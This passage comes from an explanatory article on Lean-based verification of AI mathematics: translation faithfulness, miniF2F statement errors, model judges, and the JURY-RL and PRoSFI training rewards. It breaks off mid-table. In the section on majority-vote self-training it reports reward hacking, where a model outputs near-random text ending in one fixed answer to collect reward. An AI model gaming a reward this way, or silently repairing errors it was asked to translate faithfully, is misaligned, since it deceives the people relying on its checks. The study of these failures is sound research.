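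Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing in a much larger formalization. OpenAI published Lean code to accompany its proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, but the closest Lean theorem needs *m* + 5. A later estimate in the paper also differs from the Lean version in both its form and its method of proof. Bastounis and colleagues do not allege that the written proof is wrong. Lean verifies the main theorem using the estimates proved in the code, but it has not checked the two estimates as printed.

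They also argue that faithful translation is impossible to automate in general, because resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose can be harder than the problems at any fixed level of uncomputability. This worst-case result rules out a perfect translator for every text, but it has little bearing on how often a translator will repair a missing transpose.

### Translating a step without having to prove it

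In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested whether translators repair errors in single steps. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had found free of errors, and had GPT-5.2 make each one false. Eight translators then stated the original and altered steps in Lean, without proofs. A separate prover tried to prove each statement and its negation. If it proved the translation of an altered step, the translator had very probably corrected the error.

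The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't need a model to judge whether the Lean matches the prose. It assumes the alterations are real errors, and a panel of three models judged that 97.8% of them were. It misses changes of meaning that don't affect whether the statement is true, and cases the prover can't settle, so it gives a lower bound on how often translators are unfaithful.

All four specialised translators often corrected the errors. Goedel's was the best at translating valid steps and, on the three harder problem sets, also the most likely to repair invalid ones. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, corrected errors much less often. Cornish and colleagues attribute the difference to training, because developers tune specialised translators to produce statements that a prover can prove.

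Some of the repairs were subtle. One altered step involved the equation 3^*x* = 5, and Kimina's translator declared *x* to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies the equation, so the assumptions were contradictory and Lean could prove the false conclusion. The same translator had correctly made *x* a real number in the unaltered version.

The researchers also tried cruder alterations made by a simple program. Goedel's translator repaired these even more often, with a difference of about 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder sets. This supports the suspicion that Gui and colleagues' one-character edits are easier to repair than natural mistakes.

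Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the more faithful translators in Cornish and colleagues' test but kept only 17 of 309 identifiable edits in Gui and colleagues' test, probably because the tasks differed. Cornish and colleagues asked only for a statement of one step, which can compile even if it is false. Gui and colleagues asked for a complete proof that compiles, which a false step usually prevents. A model given a single step also lacks the rest of the argument, which would help it infer what the author meant.

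If this is right, systems that use Lean to check informal proofs should translate each claim before trying to prove it, as LeanSide and FaithSieve do. People who build these systems should choose a translator based on how well it translates both true and false claims.

### ProofFlow's dependency graph

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) also translates claims one at a time, but restricts which premises can be used to prove each one. One model draws a graph of the informal proof, with an arrow from each step to the later steps that use it. A second model turns each step into a separate Lean lemma, and a third proves the lemma using only the premises that the graph allows.

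In one of their examples, the restriction stops the prover from bypassing an intermediate result. A sequence has a constant difference *d* between terms, its first term is 5 and its third is 11. In the informal proof, 11 = 5 + 2*d* gives *d* = 3, so the fifth term is 5 + 4 × 3 = 17. Without the graph, the prover showed that *d* = 3 but didn't use it, and derived 17 from the original assumptions and the formula for the fifth term. With the graph, the last step has to use the value of *d* from the informal proof.

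Cabral and colleagues tested the system on 184 undergraduate-level problems. Their main measure, ProofScore, is the average of the steps' faithfulness scores, which range from 0 to 1. A step scores 0 if it fails to compile or depends on the wrong premises.

| Method | ProofScore | Proofs in which every step compiled |
|---|---|---|
| ProofFlow with the graph | 0.545 | 37.5% |
| ProofFlow without the graph | 0.417 | 35.3% |
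| Whole proof at once | 0.123 | 14.1% |
| One step after another | 0.072 | 0.5% |

The graph raises the score by 0.128, but part of that gain comes from the scoring method. When the system enforces the graph, every step automatically gets full marks for using the right premises, even though the graph is model-generated and may be wrong. Without the graph, a model checks the premises and can mark them as wrong. The two baselines are also at a disadvantage because they used a general-purpose model while ProofFlow used specialised ones, and because a single compilation error in a whole-proof translation reduces its score to zero.

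ProofFlow can find genuine errors. When it can't prove a lemma, it tries to prove the negation, and if that works it attributes the failure to the original text. This happened for 2.2% of the steps. One of them equated 3*a*³ − 3*a*²*b* − 3*ab*² + 3*b*³ with (*a*² − *b*²)(*a* − *b*), leaving out a factor of 3. Others were ambiguous or lacked an assumption. But nobody had planted errors in these proofs, so the results don't show how many ProofFlow missed.

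Gui and colleagues' test provides that evidence, and the result is discouraging. ProofFlow restored the original text in about three-quarters of identifiable cases. Gui and colleagues ran it with smaller models than Cabral and colleagues had used, so the full system might do better, but the design allows repair in two ways that the graph does not prevent.

ProofFlow could correct errors in a proof at two stages. While building the graph, a model rewrites each step as a self-contained statement and can correct the step as it does so. ProofFlow's faithfulness check would not detect the change, because it compares the Lean lemma with the rewritten statement and not with the author's words. Errors could also be corrected during translation, for which ProofFlow uses a model from the Goedel family. In Cornish and colleagues' tests, that family had the strongest tendency to repair errors.

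Comparing each lemma with the author's original sentence would help with the first problem. For the second, Cornish and colleagues suggest training translators on invalid steps so they learn to reproduce errors. Until then, anyone using Lean to label informal proofs could plant known errors in a sample and count how many Lean still accepts.

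## miniF2F: formal statements that differ from the original problems

Translation into Lean can change a theorem as well as its proof, and Lean then certifies something other than the original problem. The best-documented case is miniF2F, a 2021 benchmark of 488 problems from textbooks and contests such as the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the American AMC and AIME. Half of the problems form the test set. Each problem has an English statement and a Lean statement. Developers usually give a prover the Lean statement and count the proofs Lean accepts, so a wrong Lean statement goes unnoticed unless someone compares it with the English.

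For *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, three researchers compared every Lean statement in miniF2F with its original problem by hand, and changed more than 300 of the statements. Of the old statements, 16 were impossible to prove, 88 were simplified, and 81 were "excessively simplified", with a goal so different that most olympiads would give little or no credit for proving it. Together these are 185 problems, or 38% of the benchmark. Many of the other changes probably only bring the wording closer to the contest's.

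Two corrected versions of miniF2F are available. In v2s ("simplified"), the English and Lean statements match, but many problems still include the answer. In v2c ("competition"), IMO and AMC problems have their original wording, so the prover has to find the answer first.

### What was wrong with the statements

Some statements omitted part of the problem. IMO 1983 Problem 6 requires proving an inequality about the sides of a triangle and finding when equality holds, but the Lean version included only the inequality. Other statements made the goal easier. IMO 1997 Problem 5 requires finding all pairs of positive integers that satisfy an equation, but the Lean version listed the three answers and required a proof that there are no others. Some used the wrong type, such as non-negative real numbers in a problem about all real numbers. Others did not declare a function that the problem describes,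 or used a Mathlib function with a different meaning.

One of the unprovable statements is false because of how Mathlib defines cube roots. The problem assumes that *r*^(1/3) + 1/*r*^(1/3) = 3 and asks for a proof that *r*³ + 1/*r*³ = 5778. Schools teach that the cube root of −8 is −2, but Mathlib's power function, which is designed to fit with complex numbers, gives (−8)^(1/3) = 1. The equation therefore also has negative solutions for which the conclusion is false, as the researchers proved in Lean.

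A problem from the 2000 AMC shows a typical correction. It asks for the maximum of *AMC* + *AM* + *MC* + *AC* when *A*, *M* and *C* are non-negative integers that add up to 12. Without their proofs, the old and new statements are roughly:

```lean
theorem before (a m c : ℕ) (h : a + m + c = 12) :
    a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c ≤ 112

theorem after (S : Set ℕ)
    (hS : S = {x | ∃ a m c : ℕ, a + m + c = 12 ∧
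      x = a*m*c + a*m + m*c + a*c}) :
    IsGreatest S 62 ∨ IsGreatest S 72 ∨ IsGreatest S 92 ∨
      IsGreatest S 102 ∨ IsGreatest S 112
```

The old theorem shows only that the expression never exceeds 112. It would still be true with 200 in place of 112, so it doesn't establish the maximum. `IsGreatest S 112` also requires that some choice of *A*, *M* and *C* gives 112. The new version lists the contest's five options, and the prover has to find the correct one.

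Not every correction fixes a real mismatch. The old statement of a 1990 AIME problem assumed that three denominators were not zero. The researchers removed these assumptions because the contest problem did not state them, but any reader would take them for granted. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, so the prover now has to rule out cases that the original problem implicitly excludes.

### From 69% to 35%

Herald, a model that translates English statements into Lean, has a reported accuracy of about 97% on miniF2F. Kimina-Prover reportedly proved 70.8% of the Lean statements. If translation failures and proof failures were independent, a system that used both models should solve 0.97 × 0.708 ≈ 69% of the problems from their English text.

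The introduction to *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* puts the combined result at 34.8%. The closest figure in its detailed results is 35.2%, a difference of one problem, and it belongs to Kimina's own translator. With Herald the result was only 27.5%. The detailed results show where the losses occurred on the original test set:

| | Kimina translator | Herald |
|---|---|---|
| Prover alone, on miniF2F's Lean statements | 65.2% | 65.2% |
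| Translations that experts judged faithful | 90.6% | 62.7% |
| Product of these two rates | 59.1% | 40.9% |
| Problems with a proof that Lean accepted | 60.2% | 41.0% |
| Problems whose proof also matched the original | 35.2% | 27.5% |

The prover accounts for a small part of the shortfall, since it scored 65.2% in the researchers' own run with 32 attempts per problem. Herald's translation errors lowered the score by another 24 points. Kimina's translator made far fewer errors and lost the most, 25 points, at the final comparison with the original problem.

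The researchers partly blame the fact that faithful translations are harder to prove than miniF2F's simplified statements. This difference in difficulty seems to have had little effect here. They tested five provers with each translator, and the share of problems with an accepted proof was always within five percentage points of the product of the translator's and the prover's separate success rates.

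The benchmark's English text is a more likely cause of the loss at the final comparison. The translators worked from that text, and the researchers kept only translations that were faithful to it. If the text was easier or vaguer than the contest problem, a faithful translation would still lead to a proof of the wrong theorem. When the same translator and prover were given the v2c text, they lost only four points at this stage and finished at 52.0%. Much of the original shortfall seems to come from the benchmark rather than the models.

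### How model and human judges of translation differed

Herald's 97% came from a model judge. One model translated the Lean statement back into English, and another compared the result with the original. When the researchers repeated this procedure with a newer model making the comparison, it passed 97.5% of Herald's test translations and 98.4% of Kimina's. Lean experts passed 62.7% of Herald's and 90.6% of Kimina's.

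These figures are not quite comparable, because each translator had 128 attempts per problem and the experts read only the first one that compiled, while the model judge seems to have had all 128 to choose from. When each translator had a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts. It passed 58.6% of Kimina's translations and the experts passed 88.1%, so it must have rejected at least a third of the translations the experts considered faithful.

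The researchers suspect that the judge hallucinates more when it has more samples, but the extra chances for error could explain the reversal on their own. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 3% of unfaithful translations, and a translator produces 128 unfaithful versions of one problem. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.97¹²⁸ ≈ 98%. A judge that rarely passes any single unfaithful translation can therefore still be very likely to pass one when a system keeps trying until something passes.

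### What the corrected versions changed

With Kimina's translator and prover, the share of problems solved faithfully rose from 35.2% on the original test set to 58.6% on v2s and 52.0% on v2c. The v2s figure may overstate the models' ability, because many v2s problems include an answer that contestants had to find, so a proof can match the v2s statement without solving the contest problem. The abstract gives the best system's improvement as 40% to 70%, but the 40% appears to belong to a different prover. With Goedel-V2 as the prover on both sets, the share rose from 49.2% on the original to 69.7% on v2s.

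Provers that started from the Lean statements did worse after the corrections. Goedel-V2's score fell from 82.0% to 74.2% on v2s and 72.5% on v2c. An older model, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-RL, proved 21 of the 45 oversimplified test statements but only 10 of their v2s versions. Repairing the 13 unprovable test statements helped Goedel-V2, which then proved 8 of them. When a benchmark contains both kinds of fault, their effects on the overall score partly cancel.

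The corrected versions, v2s and v2c, also contain faults. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checkers on 13 versions of five Lean benchmarks and found eight machine-proven faults in each of these two, including three counterexamples per version. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* reports a Lean proof for every corrected theorem, but a theorem with a real counterexample cannot be proved, so the two groups may have checked different releases.

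One of the corrections printed in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* also contains a mismatch. The answer choices in a 2021 AMC problem include 0, 1, 2 and log₂ 5, but the v2c statement lists 2, 4, 6, 30 and 32. The right answer, 2, appears in both, so the theorem is still true.

In the v2c version of IMO 1983 Problem 6, the prover must fill in a placeholder for the condition under which equality holds. The statement allows the prover to fill in the equation itself, which makes that half of the theorem trivial, so someone still has to judge whether the condition is a real answer.

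### Statements that compile and mislead

Mathlib's conventions can make a statement look right when it isn't. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of `deriv f x = 0`. This equation holds when *f* has derivative 0 at *x*, but also when *f* has no derivative there, because `deriv` has to return a value for every function at every point and Mathlib makes it return 0 in that case.

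Let *H*(*x*) be 0 for negative *x* and 1 otherwise. This function jumps at 0, so it has no derivative there. Lean can still prove `deriv H 0 = 0`, which would usually be read as the false claim that *H* has derivative 0 at 0.

The same convention can make a true claim false. A function with derivative 0 at *x* must be continuous at *x*. Here are two ways to write that in Lean:

```lean
-- False: H is a counterexample at 0
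example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) (h : deriv f x = 0) :
    ContinuousAt f x := by sorry

-- True: h says that the derivative exists and equals 0
example (f : ℝ → ℝ) (x : ℝ) (h : HasDerivAt f 0 x) :
    ContinuousAt f x := h.continuousAt
```

Either mistake would distort a test of a natural-language verifier. Rejecting the false claim about *H* would look like a false rejection because of Lean's proof, and accepting the true claim about continuity would look like a false acceptance because of Lean's counterexample.

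Subtraction causes similar trouble because Lean's natural numbers stop at 0, so 1 − 4 equals 0. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found this in a problem stating that every number of the form *a*² + 1 also has the form *b*² − 4*b* + 5, where *a* and *b* are positive integers. For example, *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 both give 2. In the Lean version, *b* = 1 gives 0 + 5 = 5, and no value of *b* gives 2, so the true claim becomes false.

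### How often compiling statements are faithful

Three papers from 2026 measured the gap between how many formal translations compile and how many are faithful to the original statement. Zhang and colleagues tested eight translation systems on 227 statements from university textbooks. In *Aria*, Wang, Xie and colleagues built a system that looks up concepts in Mathlib and writes definitions for those it can't find. In *CriticLean*, Peng, Yao and colleagues trained a model to judge translations and used it to decide when a translator should try again.

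| System and test | Compiled | Judged faithful | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 agent, 227 textbook statements | 87.2% | 57.7% | Two models, which must both agree |
| Aria, ProofNet (undergraduate problems) | 91.6% | 68.5% | A model with Mathlib's definitions |
| Aria, FATE-X (advanced algebra) | 69.0% | 44.0% | A model with Mathlib's definitions |
| Kimina translator with compiler feedback, 300 contest problems | Not reported | 59.0% | People |

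Models made most of these judgments, so some of the gap may come from the judges' mistakes. For the GPT-5.2 agent, most of the gap is real, because 23.8 of the 29.5 points come from rejected statements that human reviewers also found unfaithful. On a random sample of another system's output, the two-judge rule matched the human majority in 54 of 59 cases. Pairs of human reviewers agreed with each other in 76% to 91% of cases.

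Statements written by agents with compiler feedback passed the two-judge rule much less often after long repair loops. The pass rate was 82.9% when the agents finished in one or two steps and 11.5% when they took 19 to 24. Harder problems also take more steps, so the long loops may not have caused the lower pass rate.

The gap is much smaller for newer models. With one attempt and no tools, GPT-6 Astra compiled 94.3% of the statements and Claude Opus 5.5 compiled 96.0%. GPT-5.2, judging alone, accepted 83.3% for each, and the later review of its rejections found very few translation errors. Zhang and colleagues explain this with a formula for the share of rejections that are real errors:

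*e*(1 − *m*) / (*e*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)*f*)

Here *e* is the share of compiled statements that are unfaithful, *m* is the judge's false acceptance rate and *f* is its false rejection rate. If *m* and *f* are both 10%, then 79% of the judge's rejections are correct when *e* is 30%, but only 8% are correct when *e* is 1%. As translators improve and *e* falls, the rejection rate of a judge with fixed *m* and *f* therefore overstates *e* more and more.

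Aria's judge divides a problem into assumptions and conclusions, then compares each with the Lean version. It also receives Mathlib's definition of every term in the Lean statement. To test the judge, two algebra specialists checked the 69 FATE-X statements that compiled and found 52 faithful. The judge had accepted 42 of these 52 and 2 of the 17 unfaithful ones. By the specialists' count, Aria formalized about 52% of FATE-X faithfully instead of 44%, and the gap between its compilation rate and its faithful rate is 17 points instead of 25.

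Without the definitions, the same judge accepted 10 of the 17 unfaithful statements. The sample is small, but the difference is large and makes sense, since a judge without Mathlib's definition of `deriv` can't identify what is wrong with `deriv f x = 0`.

Peng and colleagues had people check the translations of 300 contest problems. Kimina's translator was right 42.7% of the time with one attempt. Retrying until the statement compiled raised this to 59.0%, and retrying until the trained judge also approved raised it to 86.0%.

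The 86.0% figure depends on coverage, the share of problems for which the judge approved a statement. In a separate sample of 500 problems, coverage was only 52.8% within 200 attempts. Peng and colleagues do not say whether the 86.0% includes problems without an approved statement. If it excludes them, and coverage was similar, the system produced faithful statements for about 45% of the problems, fewer than with compiler feedback alone. The judge would then be useful mainly for discarding bad statements, which is still valuable when building training data.

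On a benchmark with 250 correct and 250 incorrect translations, the best of the trained judges accepted 14.4% of the incorrect translations and rejected 11.6% of the correct ones. Fifty of the incorrect translations did not compile, which made them easy to reject. On the other 200, the judge's false acceptance rate could be as high as 18%.

### Does only the statement need a judge?

Miranda (2026), in *Judge the Spec, Not the Proof*, argues that researchers should stop testing how well models grade informal proofs. The argument has four steps:

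1. People use model judges because they can't check every line of a long argument, but a program can do so once the argument is formal.
2. The hard part of formalization is stating the theorem faithfully. Given the right statement, an agent can write the proof.
3. Lean then checks the proof, and its verdict is not another model's opinion.
4. The only question left for a judge is whether the formal statement means what people intended.

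Miranda applies this to QEDBench, for which PhD-level graders spent more than 1,000 hours marking proofs, and objects that the benchmark measures a task Lean does automatically.

The errors in miniF2F support the fourth step, since Lean accepted proofs of the wrong theorems and only a comparison with the original problems revealed the errors. Ammanamanchi and colleagues mention a similar case in research, in which an AI system solved a weaker version of a problem than Paul Erdős had intended.

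Miranda adds that no formal check can settle whether a statement is faithful. A method called BEq offers a partial check when experts already have a correct Lean version. It accepts a new statement if Lean can derive each version from the other. The derivations have to be restricted, because any two true theorems imply each other if the prover may prove each one without using the other. Ma reports results on 200 translations, 70 of them faithful. BEq accepted 51 of the faithful translations and none of the unfaithful ones, while a vote among models accepted 60 faithful and 25 unfaithful ones. But a new theorem has no trusted Lean version to compare with, so it still needs a judge.

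The second step is weaker where Mathlib lacks the necessary theory. *Formalizing Numerical Analysis* describes an agent that formalized a textbook on differential equations, a subject largely missing from Mathlib. An audit of this and two other AI-written formalizations found recurring unfaithful results that the kernel had accepted. In such areas the agent must write new definitions, and a judge must check both these and the theorem. Systems can also fail to formalize a statement correctly. A manual check found that Aria correctly stated only 6 of 14 conjectures in commutative algebra, and the other systems tested correctly stated none.

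Miranda's claim covers only proofs that can be formalized, so these cases do not refute it. They do show why judges of informal proofs are still needed, because Lean cannot check a proof until someone formalizes it. AI systems can formalize a quickly growing range of proofs, as shown by the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community verified in November 2026, so this objection should weaken with time.

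A more lasting reason to keep informal graders is that they give feedback on the argument itself. When a student hands in a proof of a known theorem, the teacher wants to know whether the student's reasoning works. An agent's own Lean proof of the theorem would not answer that. Translating the student's argument into Lean could help, but Gui and colleagues found that translators often fix errors along the way.

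miniF2F includes a 1987 AIME problem that asks for the value of 3*x*²*y*², where *x* and *y* are integers satisfying *y*² + 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517. Kimina-Prover failed to prove the answer when guided by the benchmark's original informal proof, but succeeded with a rewritten one. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* cites this as a benefit of clearer informal proofs.

But the rewritten proof contains a gap. It rearranges the equation to 3*x*²*y*² = 30*x*² + 517 − *y*² and concludes that *y*² ≤ 517 because squares are not negative. This shows only that *y*² ≤ 30*x*² + 517. The bound follows instead from the factorization in the original proof, (3*x*² + 1)(*y*² − 10) = 507, because the first factor is at least 1. Lean correctly accepted the theorem, but a good grader of the informal proof should have flagged that step.

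## JURY-RL: Lean proofs as a training reward when many answers go unproved

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems usually needs an answer key, because the reward depends on whether the model's final answer is right. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean instead of a key. The model answers each problem several times, and the most common answer becomes the candidate. If Lean proves the candidate correct, every solution that reached it earns a reward. Unlike LeanPRM, which used Lean only to label data before training, JURY-RL uses it during training, so it needs a rule for the many problems on which Lean finds no proof.

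### Rewarding the majority answer

The simplest way to train without an answer key is to treat the model's most common answer as correct. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model answer each problem 32 times and rewarded every answer that matched the majority. On two of three training sets, the model's peak accuracy was about the same as when rewards were based on the true answers. On the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the reward kept rising. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem, which guarantees that its answers match the majority.

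Training can also reinforce a shared mistake on a single problem. Suppose five of eight solutions give 12 and three give the right answer, 14. Majority voting rewards 12, so the model gives 12 more often next time. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof that, for a single problem, this process drives the probability of the most likely answer to 1, even if that answer is wrong.

But Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* that wrong votes do less damage than this argument suggests. They compared the change that majority voting would make to a model's parameters with the change that true answers would make. In all five models they tested, the two changes pointed in the same direction on average, because models train on many problems at once and mistakes on different problems mostly cancelled out. Randomly reversing 20% of the true labels did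 not alter the direction either, but reversing the same share according to response length lowered the similarity to 0.29, where 1 means the same direction.

Training on true answers still gave better results in the end. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, the model's majority answer was right on 74.7% of a set of test problems before training, 77.2% after training on majority votes and 84.5% after training on true answers. Training on majority votes becomes riskier the longer it continues. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), it eventually failed for every model except one that specialised in mathematics.

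### From a vote to a Lean proof

Chen and colleagues trained on 7,500 competition problems. At each training step, the model writes eight solutions to each of 128 problems. The system then handles each problem as follows:

1. A program extracts the eight final answers and picks the most common one as the candidate.
2. A translation model writes up to eight Lean statements, each saying that the candidate is the answer to the problem.
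3. A second model compares the Lean statements with the original problem and selects one that it considers faithful.
4. A third model makes up to 16 attempts to prove the selected statement, stopping when Lean accepts a proof.

One problem is to find the maximum of *xy*(72 − 3*x* − 4*y*), where *x* and *y* are positive and 3*x* + 4*y* < 72. In Lean, the candidate answer 1152 becomes the statement that 1152 is the least upper bound of the set of values the expression can take under these conditions. The proof shows that *x* = 8 and *y* = 6 give 1152, then uses the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means to rule out anything larger. A model judge got this case wrong because it assumed *x* and *y* were equal.

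The prover writes its own argument, so a solution that reaches 1152 through bad reasoning earns the same reward as a sound one.

### The reward when Lean finds no proof

If Lean accepts a proof, solutions with the candidate answer get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The training algorithm, GRPO, then rescales the rewards within each group of eight solutions by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation. If all eight get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that problem.

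When Lean finds no proof, giving every solution a reward of 0 would waste the problem, while rewarding the majority answer anyway could again entrench mistakes. Chen and colleagues designed a fallback called ResZero, which sets the majority answer aside and rewards the other answers according to their popularity.

Let *α* be the share of the eight solutions that give the majority answer. For a solution with any other answer, let *z* be the share of the remaining minority solutions that agree with it, and let *z̄* be the average of *z* over all the minority solutions. The rewards are

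majority solution: −*cα* + *cα*²

minority solution: *α*(*z* − *z̄*) + *cα*²

The constant *c* sets the penalty on the majority and was 0.01 in the main experiments. The term *cα*² makes the eight rewards add up to zero.

Suppose four solutions give 12, three give 15 and one gives 20. Then *α* is 0.5. Each solution that gives 15 agrees with two of the other three minority solutions, so its *z* is 2/3. The solution that gives 20 agrees with none, so its *z* is 0. The average *z̄* is 0.5.

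| Answer | Solutions | Reward if Lean proves 12 | Reward if Lean finds no proof | The same, after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 4 | 1 | −0.0025 | −0.02 |
| 15 | 3 | 0 | 0.0858 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 1 | 0 | −0.2475 | −2.42 |

Without a proof, training therefore makes the answer 15 more likely, although Lean has not checked it either. Chen and colleagues say ResZero penalises the unverified majority, but in this example nearly all of the penalty falls on the rarest answer.

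The majority can lose much more in other groups. If six solutions agree and two do not, the two minority solutions get equal rewards, so the group contains only two different reward values. Rescaling magnifies the tiny gap between them, giving each majority solution −0.58 and each minority solution 1.73 for any positive *c*. Majority voting would give the same numbers with the signs reversed.

### Results against other rewards

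Chen and colleagues trained three small models and averaged their scores on nine benchmarks, five of them in mathematics:

| Reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.0 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Majority vote | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
| Model judge | 34.0 | 30.9 | 41.6 |
| Lean, with 0 for all if unproved | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| JURY-RL (Lean with ResZero) | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
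| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

JURY-RL beats majority voting and the model judge on all three models, and roughly matches training on true answers. It also seems to keep the model's solutions more varied. When Qwen2.5-7B had 4 to 16 attempts at each mathematics problem, it solved 64.0% after JURY-RL, 62.5% after training on true answers and 54.0% after training with the judge.

The comparison with training on true answers is less clear when the model gets a single attempt, because two sets of results in *JURY-RL* disagree. For Qwen2.5-7B, the main results imply an average on the five mathematics benchmarks of 48.4% with true answers and 46.9% with JURY-RL. A separate table of single-attempt results puts JURY-RL ahead, at 48.1% to 46.6%.

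It is also hard to tell how much Lean contributed. With no reward for unproved problems, training with Lean did slightly worse than training with the model judge on two models and better on the third. Adding ResZero then raised Lean's results by 0.7 to 1.9 points. No experiment combined the model judge with ResZero, which would have shown whether Lean's verdicts were better for training than the judge's.

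Another experiment suggests that these differences may be no larger than chance variation between training runs. Chen and colleagues tried rewarding the majority answer whenever Lean found no proof. By their formulas, this is the same as plain majority voting, because the majority answer earns a reward of 1 with or without a proof. Yet Qwen2.5-7B averaged 34.2 in this experiment and 41.4 with majority voting. They attribute the drop to reinforcing a false consensus after verification fails, but that should happen equally in both runs. Chance or an undescribed difference in the setup seems more likely. Majority voting may be unusually unstable because it can collapse, but repeated training runs are still needed to confirm gaps of one or two points between the other methods.

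### Errors and coverage of the Lean pipeline

Chen and colleagues compared the verdicts with known answers on the training problems. The Lean pipeline failed to prove 12.0% of the correct answers, while the model judge rejected 3.9%. But 15.5% of the answers the pipeline accepted were wrong, compared with 24.1% for the judge. These figures imply that the judge accepted nearly twice as many wrong answers as the pipeline.

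*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyzes training with a simple pass/fail reward that is sometimes wrong. In its analysis, training improves accuracy as long as the false acceptance and false rejection rates add up to less than 1. The margin by which they fall below 1 mainly affects how fast accuracy improves. If half of the answers are correct, the margin is about 0.72 for the Lean pipeline and 0.66 for the judge, so by this analysis the two should perform similarly. The analysis does not cover errors with a pattern that the model being trained can exploit.

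Most of the pipeline's false acceptances probably come from Lean statements that differ from the original problem. The model that checks the statements was 85.3% accurate on a standard test set, but its published scores imply that it accepted about half of the unfaithful statements. On the benchmark Peng and colleagues built for CriticLean, it accepted about 19% of the incorrect translations.

Chen and colleagues also tracked one training run of Qwen2.5-7B. Lean proved the majority answer on 53.0% of problems at the start and 70.7% at checkpoint 400. The majority answer was correct on only 50.9% and 67.9%, so some of the proved answers were wrong. The following estimates combine these figures with the 12.0% of correct answers that the pipeline missed. They assume that this rate stayed constant, and that a wrong majority answer was equally likely to pass whether or not another solution was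 right.

| Of every 100 problems | Start | Checkpoint 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority right, proved | 44.8 | 59.8 |
| Majority wrong, "proved" | 8.2 | 10.9 |
| Majority right, unproved | 6.1 | 8.1 |
| Only a minority answer right, majority unproved | 6.3 | 3.6 |
| No answer right, majority unproved | 34.6 | 17.6 |

By these estimates, the pipeline accepted 17% of wrong majority answers at the start and 34% at checkpoint 400. One would expect a rise, because training reinforces the wrong answers that pass and tends to remove those that don't. Judged by the share of problems with a Lean proof, training would seem to progress steadily throughout. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that the signals available during training generally can't reveal accepted errors. Finding them requires separate checks of correctness, such as a sample of problems with known answers.

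### Why "unproved" should not mean "wrong"

The table also shows that a missing proof becomes weaker evidence of a wrong answer as training proceeds. The majority answer is right on about 13% of the unproved problems at the start and about 28% by checkpoint 400, because the model gets more problems right while the prover still fails to prove some of the correct answers. A rule that treated every unproved answer as wrong would therefore do more harm as the model improved.

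The harm would also fall unevenly. Suppose Lean rarely settles geometry problems. If unproved problems earn no reward, the model learns little geometry, but if the system penalises the majority answer, the model learns across the whole subject to avoid answers that are often right. Patterned mistakes of this kind did not cancel out in Wilson and colleagues' experiment. Coverage does vary in this way. The translation model produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of the problems in miniF2F but only 66.7% of those in the 2025 AIME, a harder contest.

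Chen and colleagues call translation failures "conservative" errors because they lead to the fallback, ResZero, instead of a false reward. But when six of the eight answers are correct and go unproved, ResZero pushes the model towards the two wrong ones. On most unproved problems, all eight answers are wrong, so any positive reward goes to a wrong answer. ResZero may still help there by stopping the model from settling on one answer. When Chen and colleagues set *c* to 0, the variety of answers fell sharply during training. Setting it to 0.1 slightly lowered accuracy.

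The model's final accuracy was similar whether the pipeline made one proof attempt or 16, even though it proved only about 30% of correct answers with one attempt and nearly 90% with 16. Chen and colleagues conclude that avoiding false acceptances matters more than proving every correct answer. Accuracy may also have held up because failures after a single attempt are fairly random and partly cancel out. Failures that remain after 16 attempts are more likely to cluster in particular subjects, so this experiment does not rule out the uneven harm described above.

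### PRoSFI: checking steps without complete Lean proofs

JURY-RL leaves the model's reasoning unchecked. One remedy would be to have the model write a complete Lean proof beside its prose. Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, tried this with a 7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles with known answers. After training, only 13.77% of its outputs on a hard test set and 4.35% on an even harder one earned the full reward, which required a correct answer and a verified proof. The proofs that compiled were often a single automated command with little relation to the prose.

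Their alternative, PRoSFI, asks for less. After its prose, the model lists its reasoning steps in a fixed format. Each entry names the premises used, the rule applied and the conclusion in formal notation. In one puzzle, the premises are that Hattie has moral courage, that everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles, and that Hattie gains respect if she stands up for hers. The model lists two steps:

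| Step | Premises used | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| s1 | Hattie has moral courage; everyone with moral courage stands up for their principles | Hattie stands up for her principles |
| Final | s1; if Hattie stands up for her principles, she gains respect | It is false that Hattie does not gain respect |

A prover then tests whether each conclusion follows from its listed premises, so the model never has to write a formal proof. A correct answer gets a reward of 1.0 if every step passes and 0.3 otherwise. A wrong answer in the right format gets 0.1, and anything else gets 0.

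In this table, an output counts as sound if its answer is correct and a model judge finds no flaw in the reasoning:

| Training reward | Hard: correct | Hard: sound | Harder: correct | Harder: sound |
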